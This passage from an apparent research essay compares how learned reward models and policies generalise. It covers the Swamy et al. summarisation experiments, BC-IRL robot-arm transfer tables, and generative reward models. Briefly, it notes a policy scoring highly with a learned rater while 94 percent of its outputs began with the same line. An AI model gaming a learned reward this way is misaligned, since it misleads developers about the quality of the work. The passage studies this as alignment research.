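In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) compared the outputs themselves. They wanted to know why training a reward model on preferences and then training a policy on its scores produces better policies than training the policy directly on the same preferences. The reward model can't add information about what people prefer, and they prove that under idealised assumptions both methods lead to the same policy.

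In practice, the detour through a reward model helped. The researchers trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using the same preference data, starting model and training algorithm for both routes. For the detour, they sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and trained the policy to prefer the top one to the bottom one. With GPT-4o as the judge, the detour's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher, whether they used all the preference data or only a fraction.

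One explanation they considered is that reward models generalise better than policies, though they point out that this is puzzling when both start from the same network and learn from the same data. They compared explicit reward models with implicit ones by having each pick the best of several summaries from a policy. The explicit models picked better summaries, but they had also been more accurate on familiar data, so their advantage on new summaries may have come from learning the original task better.

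Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that the reward is simpler than the policy that maximises it. They give the example of a maze, where a reward only has to recognise a path that reaches the exit without going through a wall, while a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, they will need less preference data to learn the reward than to learn the policy. Training on that reward then limits the search to policies that are best for some simple reward.

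They tested this account on tasks where judging should be about as hard as producing. One task asked for two-word summaries, which need little planning. Another scored summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a human-written reference summary. A judge would have to know the reference for each post, and a policy that knew it could copy it. Training a reward model first improved the win rate by about 1 percent at most in the first task and gave no improvement in the second.

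For ordinary summaries, these results support the argument from proof checking, but they also show that the advantage of judging depends on the task and the target. The two papers disagree on the narrower question of why explicit reward models are more accurate than implicit ones on familiar data. Swamy and colleagues use their account to explain this too, but the Hamiltonian cycle results show that an implicit model doesn't need to learn to produce what it judges. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* accepts that the account may still explain why the trained policies differ.

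### Training a new policy on the learned reward

In robotics, researchers can test a learned reward by training a fresh policy on it in the new setting. Szot and colleagues did this in 2023 for a simulated robot arm that has to reach a given point. They learned the reward from 100 demonstrations, with the goals in a cube whose sides were 20 cm long, and then moved to larger cubes. There they either trained a new policy from scratch on the learned reward or used the original policy without further training. The table gives the success rates in percent for their own method, BC-IRL, and for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method they compared it with:

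| Side of cube | BC-IRL, new policy | BC-IRL, original policy | Adversarial, new policy | Adversarial, original policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100 | 94 | 96 | 89 |
| 40 cm | 100 | 70 | 94 | 57 |
| 55 cm | 76 | 48 | 34 | 38 |

With BC-IRL, transferring the reward worked better than transferring the policy in all three cubes. With the adversarial method, it worked better in the two smaller cubes but not in the largest. So even on one robot task, whether the reward or the policy generalises further depends on how the researchers learned the reward and how far they moved from the demonstrations.

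BC-IRL probably does better because it repeatedly trains a policy on the current reward and then adjusts the reward so that the policy's actions match the expert's more closely. While exploring, the policy reaches places the expert never visited, so the reward has to be useful there too.

The comparison favours the reward in one respect, because the new policies could practise in the larger cubes and the original ones could not. That is a real benefit of having a reward, but it means the gap doesn't measure accuracy alone. The amount of practice also matters. In the simpler task of moving to the centre of a plane, a policy trained on the adversarial reward ended 0.53 from the goal after 5 million steps and 0.08 from it after 15 million, with the same reward both times. A researcher who stopped at 5 million steps would have blamed the reward for an error that was partly due to a lack of practice.

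Retraining also needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on the learned reward. Szot and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the arm came within 10 cm of the goal in 20 steps. If they had measured success by the learned reward, a policy could have scored well by returning to the demonstrated paths, wherever the goal was.

For language models, the outside measure is often another model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models that reason before giving a verdict with ones that answer directly. The reasoning models were more accurate in static tests, but in most cases training with the direct ones produced better policies, as rated by a separate learned reward model. That rating can miss flaws. In one highly rated case, 94 percent of the outputs from a policy trained with a direct model began with the same line. A human reader might well have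 ranked the policies differently.

Each of these experiments defines success in advance, much as GENIES always uses instruction-following as its target. People on either side of the larger dispute can agree on whether a route is valid or an arm has reached its goal. The results make it plausible that a learned reward sometimes transfers to a new setting better than a policy does. They don't test Soares's prediction, which is about the aims of far more capable systems. They also don't show that a reward can still reflect its developers' intentions in a new domain where those intentions are unsettled.

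Suppose a developer trains both a reward model and a policy to favour short text, and then asks for images. The policy produces the blank 48 MB canvas. A new policy, trained on the reward model's scores, produces the photograph of a crowd, which is a smaller file. The original policy has generalised further if brevity means taking less time to view, but the reward model has generalised further if it means taking up fewer bytes.
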